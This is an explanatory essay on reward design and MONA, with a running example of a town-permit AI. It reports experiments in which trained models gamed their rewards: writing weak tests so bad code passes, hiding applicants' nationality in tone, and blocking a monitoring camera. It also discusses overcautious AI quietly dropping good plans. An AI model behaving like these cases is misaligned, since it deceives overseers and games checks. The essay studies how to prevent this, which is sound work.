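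The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it compares them with staying at its starting position, it will tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. If it compares them with the typical route on Alice's map, it will try to do something similar. The second comparison worked best in the researchers' tests, perhaps because the new maps were much like the old ones. For the town, the first would correspond to leaving the roads alone, and the second to building another bus lane.

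The team tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that followed the formula literally often drove into lava, while those using inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always matched on the designer's map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified.

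In a harder version, the robot saw 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a label. It still mostly avoided lava when the reward was based directly on these measurements. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did noticeably worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Sorting made it harder for the cautious robot to find weights on the raw measurements that explained the designer's route, and to judge how uncertain to be about them. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The town's AI could make a similar mistake if it filed permits under "road charges" before assessing them, because that description would leave out the nightly price check, which is the reason for caution.

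Suppose the council told the AI to cut morning queues as cheaply as possible, with roads and buses in mind. An AI using inverse reward design would treat this instruction as good evidence about bus lanes but no evidence about nightly price checks, so it would probably reject the permits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning this way will also avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". If the unfamiliar square in the table held gold instead of lava, the robot would calculate the same numbers and still take the detour. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

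### Asking the designer better questions

Several of the same researchers later developed ways to get more information from the designer. In Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, designers write a separate formula for each setting instead of one for all settings. The robot combines these formulas, treating each as evidence about the same underlying wishes. In user studies with grid maps and a robot arm, this method took 51.4% less time on average, and the robot's regret in new settings was 69.8% lower. The advantage was largest when each setting contained only some of the relevant features.

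In the grid study, the researchers showed participants the route their formula should produce. The results therefore show that the method makes it easier for people to express a goal they already know, but not that it helps them find out what they want. For the town, the method would mean asking separately about the permits on a normal morning, in a snowstorm and during a hospital strike.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the agent choose the questions. In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the assistant happens to pick a good daytime one in testing. Watching it choose her favourite flight again would reveal nothing new. The agent therefore asks her to choose between two formulas, one that would book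 a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Her answer shows that she dislikes flying overnight, even though neither flight is her favourite. In simulations, as few as five small questions like this led to better decisions in new settings than ordinary inverse reward design.

The agent could ask this because "overnight" was already a feature it tracked. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the system invent situations that the designer hasn't considered. For a simulated self-driving car merging into another lane, the system looks for arrangements of traffic and obstacles that would reveal most about the designer's wishes. The designer sees what the car would do in them and revises the reward formula. In tests with simulated designers and robotics experts, this uncovered difficult cases and sped up the design process.

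The town's AI could similarly describe a morning when permits sell out and a nurse has none left, then ask the council what should happen. That would reveal the problem before a patient was waiting. But as He and Dragan note, the method works best when the system can generate every kind of situation it will later meet. The AI can't show the council a consequence that its model of the town leaves out.

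### MONA

Inverse reward design deals with instructions that leave something out. An AI can also learn a long plan whose steps look harmless but together earn a high score in a way nobody would want, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call multi-step reward hacking. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful a human or other overseer expects it to be.

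Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows. If $r_t$ is the reward at step t and T is the last step, the AI learns to choose the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

(Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA replaces the later rewards with $A_t$, the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help:

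$$r_t + A_t$$

Suppose the AI first chooses how to survey residents about the permits and then runs the scheme, and the survey determines its final score. A fair survey would earn it 5 points, and one sent mainly to people who sell their spare permits would earn it 9. With ordinary training, it learns to use the biased survey. Under MONA, the final score doesn't affect how it learns to choose a survey. An overseer scores the choice instead, and might give the fair survey 3 points and the biased one 1 simply because the fair one seems more useful. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the biased survey is a trick, as long as they see no reason to prefer it.

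A system with a short horizon still needs an overseer who can foresee later effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust a site less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. MONA relies on the overseer to foresee the loss of trust.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

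- *Writing code.* A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality ones.
- *Loan applications.* A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with concern. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
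- *Moving boxes.* On a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in only one.

The researchers designed these settings so that cheating would be rewarded. In the coding test, they also told the model it was a "bad programmer", so that it had room to improve. The experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat, but not how often such incentives arise in ordinary use.

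The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan setting, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its score as the approval for the first step. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the copy used the tone to make more profitable decisions. The town could lose the benefit in the same way if it based approval on how popular each step turned out to be in a simulation.

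Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested the box-moving task with a trained model giving the approval. In the original team's data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most set-ups only once. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

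MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. An AI can still earn approval by making a bad step sound good, and letting it explain its reasons makes this more likely. But if the town doesn't let the AI explain the permits, the overseer may not see why they would help.

### What MONA gives up

In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. The move, now known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it at the time. AlphaGo could learn it because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. When a town's AI makes a baffling proposal with a high score, either the town has missed something good or the score is wrong, and the overseer may not be able to tell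 which.

MONA allows some new ideas, since people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. An overseer would probably approve of staggered school hours as soon as someone suggested them. The permits might pass too, if a transport officer could see why each step was useful. But an overseer would reject a plan whose early steps look pointless until the last one is in place, however much residents would have liked the result.

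How much a town loses this way depends on how strict the overseer is. Under the strictest rule that Farquhar and colleagues discuss, overseers approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. The researchers think it will often be better to approve any step whose usefulness the overseer can see, even if only the AI could finish the plan. An overseer could also approve more unfamiliar plans by consulting a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on how a step will turn out. But in the loan setting, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the model would score well, leading the overseer to reward the cheating.

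In 2025, the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually detect and correct bad behaviour. They wanted to explore the method before systems became capable enough to need it.

### The cost of caution

Suppose an AI has 100 unrelated plans, each with the same odds as the permits. If it drops them all, people lose 60 plans they would have endorsed, worth 600 units in total, but avoid 40 unwanted plans that would have done 2,000 units of harm. If each unwanted plan did 10 units of harm instead of 50, dropping them all would give up 600 units of benefit to avoid 400 units of harm. Neither always avoiding unfamiliar plans nor always trying them is right in both cases.

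Caution makes sense partly because people can often adopt a good plan later but can't always undo a bad one. Suppose the permits would bring their gain of 10 units evenly over ten years. If the town would endorse the scheme, it loses 1 unit by waiting a year for a reliable answer, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, compared with −14 for going ahead now. The losses from a mistake also fall on people who never agreed to take the risk. And an AI that searches for high scores will tend to find plans that its reward model overrates, so the 60% estimate may be too high.

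On the other hand, leaving things alone does no harm in these calculations. If traffic were getting so much worse that doing nothing would leave the town 15 units worse off, going ahead at −14 would be slightly better than dropping the plan. This matters more for a new medical treatment than for a road scheme, since some patients may not survive another year of waiting. A preference for familiar plans also favours people who are doing well under the current arrangements. Ruth, who sits in the eight o'clock traffic to reach her patients, has more to lose from this preference than a neighbour who works from home.

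People are also less likely to notice when an AI is too cautious. Residents will complain to the council if the town adopts a scheme they hate, but they can't complain about losing one they would have loved if the AI dropped it without telling anyone. An AI that learned only from complaints would become more cautious over time, whether or not this was good for the town. It could counter this by keeping a public list of the plans it dropped and its reasons, so that residents could ask for one to be reconsidered.

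An AI needs less confidence to mention a plan than to carry it out. In the permit example, it needs an 83% chance of endorsement to justify going ahead. But if the burden of asking is 1 unit and the answer is reliable, a 10% chance is enough to justify asking. Residents can't evaluate hundreds of plans, though, so the AI still has to choose which ones to ask about.

If the AI asks only about the plans it is most confident in, unfamiliar ones will be dropped before anyone hears of them. Suppose a bus lane has a 95% chance of endorsement and the same stakes as the permits. The AI could go ahead with it for an expected gain of 7, and a reliable answer would add 2.5, raising the gain to 9.5. A reliable answer about the permits would raise their value from 0 to 6, so asking about them would be a better use of residents' time.
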